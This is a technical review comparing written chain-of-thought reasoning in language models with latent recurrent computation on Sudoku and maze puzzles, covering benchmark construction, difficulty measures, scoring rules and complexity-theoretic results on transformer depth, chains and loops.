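# Chain-of-thought versus latent recurrent computation on Sudoku and maze puzzles

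## The puzzles and the two ways of solving them

Sudoku grids and mazes are standard tests of whether a neural network can search, that is, try possibilities and discard those that fail until it finds a complete answer. A large language model writes out its reasoning as text, a small piece at a time, before giving the answer. A recurrent solver, a small network trained on only one kind of puzzle, instead updates an internal array of numbers, called its hidden state, many times and then outputs the whole board at once. It is hard to tell whether a model that writes out its reasoning searches worse than one that updates a hidden state, because the two also differ in size, training data and the range of tasks they can do.

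The question began to draw attention in 2025, when Wang, Li and colleagues reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that a recurrent network with 27 million parameters could solve hard Sudokus and mazes on which the language models they tested scored 0%. The language models of October 2026 scored above 0% on such puzzles.

### Sudoku: propagation, guesses and backtracks

*Sudoku as a Constraint Problem* (Simonis, 2005) defines Sudoku for any size. A puzzle of order *n* has a grid of *n*² by *n*² cells, each holding a number from 1 to *n*², and no number may repeat within a row, a column or one of the *n* by *n* blocks. The familiar 9×9 newspaper puzzle is order 3. Some cells are filled in at the start, and a well-posed puzzle has exactly one solution. Sudoku is a constraint satisfaction problem, meaning it consists of variables (the cells), the values they can take, and rules about which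 combinations of values are allowed.

An order-2 puzzle is small enough to work through here, with its solution on the right:

```
1 . . .      1 2 3 4
. . . 2      3 4 1 2
. . 4 .      2 1 4 3
. 3 . .      4 3 2 1
```

A solver begins by listing each blank cell's candidates, the numbers that could still go there. *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006) shortens these lists with two rules. If a cell has only one candidate left, no other cell in its row, column or block can take that number. If a number has only one possible place left in a row, column or block, it goes there. Each change can lead to others, in a process called constraint propagation.

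Propagation alone solves the small puzzle. Row 1 already has a 1, column 3 has a 4 and the top-right block has a 2, so the third cell of row 1 must be 3. The fourth cell cannot be 1 or 3, which are already in the row, or 2, which is in column 4, so it must be 4. That leaves 2 for the second cell, and the other nine blanks can be filled in the same way.

Each of these steps follows a rule that *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) describes as sound, meaning that it removes candidates without ever ruling out a solution. A guess, however, can be wrong. Suppose a solver had started with the second cell of row 1, whose candidates are 2 and 4, and tried the 4. The last two cells of the row would then need a 2 and a 3, but the top-right block already has its 2. This contradiction would force the solver to backtrack, which means removing the 4, restoring the grid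 as it stood before the guess, and placing the 2 instead.

The guess was unnecessary here, but on a 9×9 example from a list of hard puzzles, Norvig found that the two rules stalled with 61 cells undecided and about 4.6 × 10³⁸ combinations of candidates remaining. The cell in row 8, column 7 could be 6 or 9. Trying 9 leads to a contradiction, so the answer is 6, which eliminates half of the combinations. By propagating after every guess, the program finished after examining only 25 possibilities. Stronger rules might have needed fewer. As Simonis points out, whether a puzzle needs guessing depends on the propagation method, so the number of guesses reflects both the puzzle and the solver.

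### Mazes: a search that spreads

In a maze the task is usually to find the shortest route from a start to a goal. Breadth-first search does this by marking the start 0, its open neighbours 1, their unmarked neighbours 2, and so on until the goal has a number. In the maze below `#` is a wall, and the grid on the right holds the marks:

```
S . . #      0 1 2 #
. # . .      1 # 3 4
. # # .      2 # # 5
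. . # G      3 4 # 6
```

The search splits at the start. One branch runs down the left side to a dead end numbered 4, and the other reaches the goal, numbered 6. The program then traces the route back from the goal, moving each time to a neighbour with the next lower number.

Breadth-first search never has to undo a guess in a maze, because it follows every branch at once, and its work grows only with the number of open cells. In Sudoku, the number of combinations multiplies with each empty cell. No program can follow 10³⁸ branches at once, so a solver has to choose a candidate and be able to undo that choice.

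Both puzzles are usually scored by exact-match accuracy, the share of puzzles whose whole output matches the stored answer. A Sudoku grid with 80 correct digits and one wrong one counts as a failure.

### Writing tokens and rewriting a state

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, each about the size of a short word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other positions into each vector, and then a small network transforms each vector separately.

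Designers choose the number of layers before training, so a single pass through them has the same depth for an easy puzzle as for a hard one. This fixed depth puts formal limits on what one pass can compute.

At the end of the stack, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. In autoregressive generation, the software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each position can draw only on the positions before it. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains that adding a token therefore leaves the representations of the earlier tokens unchanged. This saves a great deal of computation, but it also means that the model never revises what it computed for an earlier token.

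A chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes as tokens before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with its steps written out. Accuracy on math word problems rose sharply, but only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Each extra token requires another pass through the model's layers, so a longer chain uses more computation. But when the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, it was only about as accurate as it was without a chain, so the extra computation was not enough by itself.

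Latent recurrent computation gets its extra depth differently, by applying the same network block to a hidden state again and again without writing tokens in between. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, write one common form of it as

*u*ₖ = *T*(*u*ₖ₋₁, *d*)

where *d* is the puzzle, *u*ₖ is the hidden state after pass *k*, and *T* is the block, with the same weights every time. A second, smaller network then converts the last state into an answer. If a further pass leaves the state unchanged, the network has reached a fixed point.

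A language model receives the order-2 Sudoku as a row of characters. It might write that the second cell of row 1 can be 2 or 4, that it will try 4, that this leaves no place for a 2 in the row, and that the cell must therefore be 2. The failed guess stays in the text, so every later token depends on a context that contains both the 4 and its retraction, and the model has to keep track of which statements still hold. It then fills in the other blanks one at a time. If it writes a wrong digit and doesn't correct it, the mistake becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

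A recurrent solver holds a vector for each of the 16 cells and revises all of them on each pass. An idealised solver that only applied the first propagation rule everywhere at once would settle four cells on the first pass, one in each row, and the other eight on the second, after which nothing would change. Trained networks learn their own update and need not behave this neatly, although their early passes can look similar. *Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) shows the successive states of a Sudoku network that, after its first step, had already ruled out the given digits 6 and 4 for the other cells in their row.

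### What differs besides the medium

A written trace, the full text of the intermediate steps, grows with every step, while a hidden state stays the same size however long the network runs. This matters for backtracking, because undoing a guess requires some record of the position before it. Norvig's program keeps this record by copying the candidate lists for every guess. A written trace already contains the record, provided the model can find the right place in it. A network that uses only a hidden state has to store whatever it needs for backtracking in the same vectors that hold the current attempt.

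The hidden state looks stronger for revision, because any pass can change any cell and an early error can disappear without a trace. In CoT, the model can only correct an error by writing more text, and the error stays in the chain. This is Wang and colleagues' main complaint about CoT. They argue that one misstep, or steps in the wrong order, can derail the whole process. Results on much simpler problems give this some support. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had ended in a wrong answer to a math word problem, and in 46% of them the reasoning was almost correct apart from a slip such as a calculator error or one missing step. A hard Sudoku needs a far longer chain, which gives the model many more chances to slip. Overwriting also has a risk, since the network can replace a correct digit as well as a wrong one.

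Recurrent solvers typically learn from puzzles and answers alone, which is solution-only training. Teaching a model to write good steps requires examples of good steps, and Wei and colleagues note that large sets of written rationales are costly. For puzzles, a search program can supply examples cheaply by logging its own work. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, did this with A\*, a relative of breadth-first search that also estimates the distance left to the goal. Each line of their log records a cell joining or leaving the search, with its coordinates and two costs. Their 3×3 example takes nine lines, or 45 tokens, to find a four-cell route, and one of the logged cells is not on that route. Training a model to write such a log before the answer is trace training.

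Lehnert and colleagues also trained transformers on mazes and answers without the logs. Researchers can therefore vary the training data and the type of network separately. A comparison that changes both at once cannot show which made the difference.

An observer can inspect the intermediate steps of both methods. A chain of thought is in plain language, and Wei and colleagues call it a window into the model's behaviour, but they leave open how far it describes the computation that produced the answer. A hidden state is unreadable on its own, but researchers can run the network's output layer on the intermediate states to see what board it would have given at each step. When Wang and colleagues did this on mazes, their network seemed to hold several paths at first and then drop the blocked ones. On Sudoku, the sequence of boards resembled a search with backtracking. Wang and colleagues present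 this as a first look and say that a definitive account of the algorithm is still missing.

### Recurrent puzzle solvers before 2025

Recurrent solvers are much older than the dispute. The Sudoku network of Palm and colleagues gives each of the 81 cells its own hidden state. At every step, each cell sends a learned message to the 20 others that share its row, column or block, adds up the messages it receives, and updates its state. A one-step version solved no puzzles. After 32 steps, the number used in training, the network solved 94.1% of puzzles with only 17 digits given. Running it for 64 steps raised this to 96.6% without further training.

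In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to transformers. They replaced the stack of distinct layers with a single block, applied repeatedly, that updates the vectors at all positions in parallel. They also added a learned rule for when each position should stop. They tested the model on language and simple algorithmic tasks, but not on Sudokus or mazes.

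Maze researchers took more interest in test-time compute, the computation used to solve a puzzle after training. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 9×9 mazes with 20 passes and tested them on 13×13 mazes. The networks solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 passes and more than 70% with 25.

However, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* that such networks get worse when they run for too many passes, a failure they named overthinking. To prevent this, they fed the puzzle back in on every pass and trained the network to improve partly worked states without indicating how many passes had come before. After training on 9×9 mazes, the new networks solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average, and a model run for much longer solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201. When the researchers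 replaced the hidden state with one from a different maze, the network still reached the solution to its input maze.

At least one of these networks had not learned a general method for solving mazes. Knutson and colleagues compared it with dead-end filling, a procedure that keeps blocking any open cell with a single open neighbour (other than the start and the goal) until only the route is left. The two gave the same output on 98.8% of about 143,000 test mazes. The network failed on mazes with loops, as dead-end filling does. But it also failed on many mazes where the start has more than one open neighbour, as in the small maze above, which dead-end filling can solve. The start was a dead end in all of its training mazes, and its accuracy on 9×9 mazes, the size it had trained on, dropped from 100% to 72% when the start was not a dead end.

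## How the difficulty of Sudoku and maze benchmarks is measured

Two sets of puzzles can look alike but differ in ways that affect a network's performance, as the mazes of Knutson and colleagues did. A solve rate therefore means little unless we know how hard the puzzles were and what counted as a solution. Researchers have judged Sudoku difficulty by the number of clues, the techniques a person would need, the number of guesses a program makes and the length of the program's trace.

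### Clues and human techniques

The simplest measure of a Sudoku puzzle's difficulty is its number of clues, the digits given at the start. Fewer clues leave more cells to fill, and a 9×9 puzzle needs at least 17 to have a unique solution. Palm and colleagues tested their recurrent network on 17-clue puzzles, where it scored 96.6%. Wang and colleagues argue that a low clue count is a misleading sign of difficulty, because when there are so few clues, each must carry information that the others lack, and such clues tend to open many direct routes to the solution. The network's score on 17-clue puzzles is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on harder ones.

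The hard puzzles that Wang and colleagues collected for their Sudoku-Extreme benchmark do not have especially few clues. Davis and colleagues counted about 56 blank cells per puzzle in a sample of 256, which leaves about 25 clues. They also note that blanking the same number of random cells in a solved grid gives much easier puzzles.

In another experiment, Davis and colleagues generated snowflake Sudokus, a variant played on joined hexagons with the digits 1 to 6. The puzzles were minimal, meaning that removing any clue would allow a second solution. The simplest rules alone were still enough to solve between 41% and 96% of them, depending on the size of the puzzle.

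Another way to grade a puzzle is by the hardest technique a person needs to solve it. The easiest techniques are Norvig's two propagation rules, which Sudoku players call naked and hidden singles. A naked pair is slightly harder to spot. If two cells in a row can each hold only 3 or 7, they use up both digits, so no other cell in the row can hold either. An X-wing involves two rows. If the digit 5 has only two possible places in each of two rows, and these places lie in the same two columns, the two rows supply the 5 for both columns, so no other cell in those columns can hold a 5.

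All of these techniques remove candidates without guessing. According to Wang and colleagues, elementary techniques that involve one digit at a time are enough to solve every puzzle in the Kaggle collection, the Sudoku dataset most often used in research. A high score on that collection shows that a model can propagate constraints, but it is little evidence of whether the model can search.

Grading a Sudoku by the hardest technique it requires ignores how many steps the solution takes and how hard the technique's pattern is to spot. The grade also depends on which techniques are on the grader's list, and a puzzle that the listed techniques cannot solve is graded only as "needs guessing". A grade meant for people may not apply to programs. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2011 paper by Pelánek on rating Sudoku difficulty to support the claim that human strategies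 differ greatly from those of search programs.

### Guesses and backtracks

Davis and colleagues rated their snowflake puzzles automatically, by counting the guesses a simple solver makes. The solver applies naked and hidden singles until nothing changes, then guesses in a cell with the fewest candidates. They discarded every puzzle that required no guesses, and the median puzzle in the remaining test set required three.

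Simonis tied the need for guesses to the propagation method, but their number also depends on the order in which a program tries things. The order-2 Sudoku that propagation solves without a guess shows this:

```
1 . . .      1 2 3 4
. . . 2      3 4 1 2
. . 4 .      2 1 4 3
. 3 . .      4 3 2 1
```

A cruder program that does no propagation goes through the blank cells from left to right and top to bottom, writes the lowest digit that breaks no rule, and backtracks whenever a cell has no legal digit. On this puzzle it never backtracks, because the lowest legal digit is always the right one.

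If the same program tries the highest digit first, it puts a 4 in the second cell of row 1 and a 3 in the third, then finds no legal digit for the last cell, so it goes back and replaces the 4 with a 2. In row 2 it starts with another 4, which leaves no legal digit for the cell beside it, and it backtracks again. The same puzzle now takes two backtracks instead of zero, only because the program tried the digits in a different order.

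The way a solver chooses which cell to guess also affects how much computation a puzzle takes. The solver that Davis and colleagues built for Sudoku-Extreme uses a trained network to remove candidates and guesses when the network gets stuck. With the same network, it needed 3.9 batched network calls per solved puzzle when it picked the cell for each guess at random, and 13.9 when it picked a cell with the fewest candidates, as their rating program does.

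Backtrack counts are comparable only if they come from the same program with the same settings. Wang and colleagues used tdoku, a solver that uses propositional logic to avoid many of the guesses a simpler program would make. A puzzle that still makes tdoku backtrack often is hard by a fairly strict standard, but its count cannot be compared with the 25 possibilities that Norvig's program examined on his hard example.

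### The length of a solver's trace

A backtrack count is the same whether a guess fails immediately or after 30 more digits. The solver's trace is longer in the second case, because it includes every digit placed on a failed branch.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, measured the difficulty of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles by counting the tokens in a depth-first solver's trace, the written record of its steps. A depth-first solver follows one guess as far as it can before trying another. Theirs branches on the cell with the fewest candidates and breaks ties in a fixed order, so each puzzle has exactly one trace. They set limits between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens for training small transformers to imitate the solver step by step. The traces for the 100 hardest test puzzles are each between 1 and 9 million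 tokens long.

The length of a solver's search trace comes closest to measuring the burden on a language model, because it is the amount of text the model would have to write to copy the search. It still depends on the solver and the log format. A program that records every removed candidate writes far more than one that records only its guesses. A model that found a better method could also solve the puzzle with much less text than the trace contains.

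Trace length also measures only time. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that their solver needs the same amount of space for easy and hard puzzles. No matter how long the search runs, it only has to store the current position and the open guesses, which can never outnumber the blank cells.

Solver-based difficulty ratings only roughly predict which puzzles a neural network will fail to solve. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, compared a recurrent network's accuracy with the solver-based ratings that come with Sudoku-Extreme. The network solved some puzzles with extremely high ratings and failed on some with lower ones.

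### How Wang and colleagues built Sudoku-Extreme

Wang and colleagues combined existing collections to get a set of puzzles that simple techniques could not fully solve. A little over a quarter of the pool, 1,149,158 puzzles, came from easier sources: the Kaggle collection, the 17-clue puzzles and an unbiased sample of Sudokus in general. The other 3,104,157 came from Magictour 1465, Forum-Hard and Forum-Extreme, lists that Sudoku enthusiasts regard as exceptionally difficult.

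Wang and colleagues divided the pool into 3,831,994 training puzzles and 422,786 test puzzles. (Together these are 1,465 more than the sum of the two source totals, so the second total probably leaves out the Magictour list.) Sudoku has symmetries, so swapping all the 3s with all the 7s, or turning the grid on its side, produces a puzzle that looks new but has the same logic. The team made sure that no such transformation could turn a training puzzle into a test puzzle, since otherwise a network could score well by recognising altered versions of puzzles it had trained on.

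Their main experiments start with only 1,000 of the training puzzles and apply the same symmetries to generate more. Huang and colleagues, who follow the same procedure, put the enlarged training set at 1,001,000 grids. The added grids do not increase the variety of logic in the original puzzles.

The program tdoku backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle on Sudoku-Extreme, against 0.45 times on the puzzles from Sudoku-Bench. Because the same program produced both counts, the large gap is good evidence that Sudoku-Extreme demands more search. However, the mean doesn't show how much difficulty varies within the set. Sudoku-Extreme draws on the Kaggle and 17-clue collections, so it must contain many puzzles that need little or no guessing and others that need well over 22 backtracks. A network that solves half of Sudoku-Extreme may be solving mostly the easier half.

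The size of the test set is a smaller problem. Running a slow model on all 422,786 puzzles takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use a sample. Huang and colleagues drew 2,048 puzzles at random, called the sample Sudoku-Lite, and scored three recurrent solvers on both sets. All three scored two to three points lower on the sample. Differences of that size between papers may come from the choice of test puzzles.

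### Why Sudoku-Bench can still be hard

The average of 0.45 backtracks, which makes Sudoku-Bench look trivial, probably covers only a small part of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues describe the puzzles they measured as handmade, which matches a supplementary set of 100 ordinary Sudokus from Nikoli, the company that popularised the puzzle. Nikoli's setters design their puzzles to reward human-like reasoning, so it is unsurprising that a logical solver rarely has to guess.

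The main benchmark of Seely and colleagues also has 100 puzzles (15 are 4×4, 15 are 6×6 and 70 are 9×9), but only 20 are ordinary Sudokus. The others are variants with extra rules, such as requiring the digits along an arrow to add up to the digit in the circle at its base. Many variants start with few digits or none, which leaves a solver with almost nothing to propagate. The solver must first find the break-in, a deduction from how the rules interact that yields the first digits.

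Seely and colleagues explain the break-in of a puzzle called *Ascension*, which starts with an empty grid. Besides the arrows, it has a rule that two cells a chess knight's move apart cannot hold the same digit. The solver has to make three observations:

1. The digit in a circle must also appear somewhere in a neighbouring block. The ordinary rules, the arrow and the knight rule exclude all but two cells there, and the same pattern holds for the other marked circles.
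2. Digits on an arrow are smaller than the digit in its circle. Combined with the first observation, this means that five circles running from the lower left to the upper right must hold increasing digits.
3. One of the digits on the second circle's arrow equals the first circle, which is itself a sum of two digits. The second circle is therefore a sum of three digits. Only 6 is large enough for that and still leaves room for three larger digits, so the last three circles must be 7, 8 and 9.

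An expert took about four and a half minutes to find the break-in and about 35 minutes to finish the puzzle, which is rated only two stars out of five for difficulty. None of the language models that Seely and colleagues tested in 2025 found the break-in, and the best solved under 15% of the whole benchmark.

Seely and colleagues acknowledge that a program could easily solve *Ascension* once someone had written its rules as constraints, so they tested the models without tools. They also mention puzzles whose rules exist only in ordinary language and are hard to turn into constraints. Understanding the rules is part of the difficulty of these puzzles, and counting a standard solver's guesses or tokens would not measure that part.

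### Maze-Hard and the length of the path

Wang and colleagues measure a maze's difficulty by the length of its shortest path. Their benchmark, Maze-Hard, consists of 30×30 mazes made with Lehnert and colleagues' generator. They kept only mazes whose shortest path is longer than 110 steps, and used 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. These paths wind a great deal, since even opposite corners of the grid would be only 58 steps apart without walls.

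They chose path length because of how breadth-first search spreads. On parallel hardware, the search can mark all cells at the same distance from the start in one round. A goal 110 steps away then takes 110 rounds, however many side branches the search explores. If a neural network solves mazes in a similar way, the path length indicates how many sequential steps it needs.

Path length misses other features that affect a network's performance. Two mazes with equally long routes can differ in the number of loops and dead ends, or in whether the start is a dead end, which had a strong effect in Knutson's study. Path length also hardly varies within Maze-Hard, where Huang and colleagues found an average of 113.79 steps, just above the cut-off. It therefore explains why these mazes are harder than small ones, but can explain little about why a network solves one of them and fails on another.

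### How the scoring rule changes maze results

A well-posed Sudoku has one solution, but a maze can have many shortest paths. In an open 2×2 square, two paths connect opposite corners, both two steps long. A route that crosses 20 such squares has 2²⁰ (over a million) versions, all the same length. Davis and colleagues report that a typical Maze-Hard maze has millions of shortest paths, but the dataset stores only one of them.

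If a scoring program compares a network's output with the stored path, it rejects every other shortest path, even though each is a perfect solution. Davis and colleagues measured how much this matters. They retrained two recurrent solvers, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of Wang and colleagues and a smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), and scored each trained network both ways:

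| Network | Output equals the stored path | Output is any shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 16.7% | 84.6% |
| TRM | 84.5% | 91.9% |

HRM's score changes by 68 points depending on which rule is used, while TRM's changes by 7. TRM appears about five times as good as HRM under exact match, but the two are fairly close under the more lenient rule.

TRM reproduced the stored path surprisingly often. If the generator had picked that path at random from millions, a match would almost never happen, so the generator probably breaks ties in some regular way that a network can learn. HRM rarely matched the stored path, perhaps because Davis and colleagues trained this HRM on rotated and mirrored copies of the mazes, which would scramble any preference for one direction. Wang and colleagues did not use such copies for mazes, so the 16.7% is weak evidence of how their own HRM would have scored.

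The HRM paper states the lenient rule, under which a path is correct if it is valid and as short as possible, but Davis and colleagues say that HRM and TRM count only the stored path as correct. If so, the published maze scores understate how many mazes these networks solved, because many correct solutions differ from the stored path. The retrained scores are biased upward, because Davis and colleagues reported each network's best saved version and used the test mazes to choose it. They did this because training was unstable for every method.

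The single stored path also affects training. Huang and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on these mazes remained unstable after extensive tuning and did not improve reliably when they ran for longer. They attribute this to the labels, because training penalises a network for producing any correct path other than the stored one. They note that Lehnert and colleagues had already dealt with this problem by accepting any optimal path when their search broke ties at random.

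### Maze-Unique

To remove the ambiguity, Huang and colleagues built Maze-Unique from perfect mazes, which have no loops and therefore exactly one route between any two cells. In each 30×30 maze, they sampled pairs of start and goal cells until the path length fell within a target range. They removed duplicates across the 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes. The average path is 119.75 steps, slightly longer than in Maze-Hard.

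Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026) chose Maze-Unique in *Flow Reasoning Models* because each maze has only one path, so scoring a route against the stored answer always gives the same result as checking that it is valid and optimal.

This also changes the task. In a maze without loops, any route that doesn't double back is the shortest, so a solver never has to compare route lengths. Dead-end filling, which blocks off every side branch, solves every such maze. Its running time depends on the depth of the dead ends, not the length of the route, so the measure of difficulty assumes a particular method, as it does for Sudoku. In the 4×4 maze used earlier, breadth-first search needs six rounds to reach the goal, but dead-end filling can clear the only side branch in four.

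Maze-Unique is not necessarily easier for a network than Maze-Hard. Huang and colleagues report that HRM solved only 0.3% of Maze-Unique. Scores on the two sets are not interchangeable, and researchers have mixed them up at least once. Huang and colleagues list 44.9% as TRM's accuracy on Maze-Unique, but Helbling and colleagues say that this figure comes from the original TRM paper and refers to Maze-Hard. When Helbling and colleagues trained a small version of TRM on Maze-Unique, it solved 77.9%.

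### Correct cells, wrong answers and missing answers

In all of these scores, a board counts as solved only if every cell is correct. Counting correct cells instead gives much higher numbers that are easy to misread. If a network got each cell right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 57% of Sudokus with 56 blanks, but only about one in 8,500 mazes with 900 cells. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide. In Maze-Hard, a network that marked no path would still get about 87% of the cells right, because the route covers so little of the grid.

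Wang and colleagues train HRM on an error averaged over all cells but test it on whole boards, so progress in training may not immediately improve the score. Seely and colleagues use a measure between the two. In one version of their test, a model places one or more digits at a time, and the test ends at its first mistake. They report both how many digits it placed correctly and whether it finished the puzzle. This distinguishes a model that fails immediately from one that completes most of the puzzle.

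Whole-board scoring also counts an answer with a formatting error as a failure, even if the route is correct. When Davis and colleagues gave Maze-Hard to language models, a common error was a row with 29 characters instead of 30.

A solver can fail a puzzle by returning a wrong answer or by abstaining, which means returning no answer. HRM and TRM always output a board, so every Sudoku they fail to solve is a wrong answer. In tests by Davis and colleagues, HRM gave wrong answers to 44.6% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and TRM to 20.5%. Davis and colleagues' own solver searches until it reaches a complete grid in which it detects no contradiction, and it abstains if it runs out of steps.

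Accuracy alone can hide the difference between wrong answers and abstentions. Davis and colleagues trained two weakened versions of their solver on Sudoku-Extreme, and both solved about 26% of the puzzles. One, which had no component for detecting contradictions, returned 300 wrong grids in 409 attempts and never abstained. The other, trained without the extra penalty for removing a correct candidate, abstained 298 times in 403 attempts and gave only two wrong answers.

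How much this matters depends on how easily a user can check an answer. A short program can check any Sudoku grid against the rules and the clues, and can turn a wrong answer into an abstention with very little computation. For a maze, a program can easily check that a path reaches the goal, but it has to run another search to check that no shorter path exists. On Maze-Hard, the full solver of Davis and colleagues failed 36 times in six runs of 1,000 mazes each. Three of the failures were abstentions, and in 31 others the path reached the goal but was too long, usually by two steps. Two steps is the smallest possible excess, because the lengths of any two routes between the same cells of a square grid differ by an even number.

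## What theory says about depth, written steps and loops

A short program can check a finished Sudoku grid, but nobody knows a method that quickly solves every Sudoku as the grids get larger. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources they need, makes this contrast precise. Researchers have also used it to work out what a transformer can compute in a single pass, with a written chain of thought, or when run in a loop.

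### Puzzles that grow

P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Deciding whether a partly filled Sudoku grid of order *n* has a solution is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Breadth-first search finds a shortest path through a maze in polynomial time.

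Both statements concern puzzles that grow without limit. There are only finitely many 9×9 Sudokus, and in principle a large enough table could list all their answers. A theorem about growing inputs therefore cannot prove that a network must fail on 9×9 Sudokus or 30×30 mazes. It applies to them only by analogy, as a guide to which resource a method will probably lack on harder puzzles.

### One pass through a fixed stack

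Theorists compare a transformer with a fixed number of layers to a shallow circuit. Each gate in the circuit takes in 0s and 1s and outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates. These circuits can count and compare many values at once, but they probably cannot carry out a long series of operations in which each depends on the result of the last.

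According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, nearly all known results place transformers without a CoT inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list problems that probably lie outside it. One is deciding whether a path connects one node to another in a directed graph, a network of points joined by one-way arrows. *Let Me Think!* (2025) also cites the TC⁰ limit as evidence that a single pass cannot determine whether two nodes are connected. These conclusions rest on standard but unproven assumptions that TC⁰ is smaller than certain other classes. A maze is a special kind of graph, flat and with passages that run both ways, so results about graphs in general may not apply to it.

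Wang and colleagues begin the case for their recurrent network with this limit, arguing that fixed depth keeps language models from complex algorithmic reasoning, at least "in a purely end-to-end manner". The qualification matters because the limit applies to one pass, and a CoT uses a new pass for every token. The limit also applies to their own network, which can run only up to a preset number of passes and so amounts to a deep stack of fixed depth. A recurrent solver can leave TC⁰ only if its number of passes grows with the size of the puzzle.

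### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's computational power depends on the length of its chain of thought. In their proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token in the chain records one step of the machine: its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The next token depends on the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape, which the transformer retrieves by using attention to find the last token that recorded a write there.

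In this way, *t* tokens can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine. Simulating a chain on a Turing machine takes longer, because every new token can draw on all the earlier ones. With *n* for the length of the input, and leaving out logarithmic factors on the right, the result is

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²)

where TIME(*t*) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) is the set that a transformer can solve with about *t* written tokens. The consequences depend on how quickly the chain grows with the input:

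| Length of the chain | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, but probably not directed reachability |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can, which means a device with a fixed amount of memory |
| About *n*² | Directed reachability as well |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A chain of polynomial length is therefore enough for shortest paths, but not for Sudoku grids of every size unless P equals NP. A transformer can still solve these grids by writing out a search, but the search may grow exponentially with grid size. Every known method has this limit, including loops. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that even a polynomial number of passes through a large model may take too much computation in practice.

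Their proof assumes that the numbers inside the network gain precision as the chain grows, and that each attention head divides its attention equally among the best-matching tokens. Real models use low precision and softmax attention, which is smoother. Brösamle and Eckstein proved a similar result under these conditions, but their networks must get slightly deeper and wider as the chain gets longer. They estimate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The same kind of rounding can break the earlier constructions at short lengths, even with 32 bits.

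A longer chain also keeps adding power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable length *r*(*n*) of at least *n*, and any ε above zero,

CoT(*r*(*n*)) ⊊ CoT(*r*(*n*)¹⁺ᵋ)

Some problems need more than about *n* tokens but no more than about *n*^1.01. The simulations between chains and Turing machines would by themselves establish only a gap between *t* and *t*⁹ tokens. Le and colleagues narrowed the gap by padding the input with filler symbols, which makes the same chain short relative to its input. Their proof shows that such problems exist, but not whether Sudoku is one of them.

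### What loops add

A looped transformer applies the same block repeatedly, as recurrent solvers do. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that *m* loops can reproduce *m* steps of CoT. Their construction adds *m* blank slots to the input. On each loop, a counter opens one slot, attention brings in the result from the previous slot, and a small network chooses a token. By the end, the hidden state contains the whole chain.

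Loops are therefore at least as powerful as a CoT without random choices, provided that the hidden state has room for the chain. The Sudoku network of Palm and colleagues has one vector for each cell and no blank slots. The proof gives no reason to think that a network of that shape could store a million-token search trace.

But a loop can update every position at once, so it does not have to imitate a chain. Suppose a network has to combine eight shuffles of a deck of cards into one. Working from left to right takes seven steps. Combining them in pairs leaves four shuffles after the first round, two after the second and one after the third. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single layer looped about log₂ *n* times can combine *n* operations of this kind.

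They also trained networks to add 32 three-digit numbers. One layer looped 12 times was correct 99.6% of the time, almost as accurate as 12 separate layers with 12 times as many parameters. The same layer used once was never correct, so the task needed depth but did not need different weights in each layer.

### Size against depth

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares the two methods on other problems by representing a computation as a graph. Each node is an intermediate result, with arrows to the results that depend on it. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of its longest path. A written chain can compute one node at a time, so the number of steps it needs is proportional to the graph's size. A looped transformer can compute all the nodes at the same level together, so the number of loops it needs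 is proportional to the depth.

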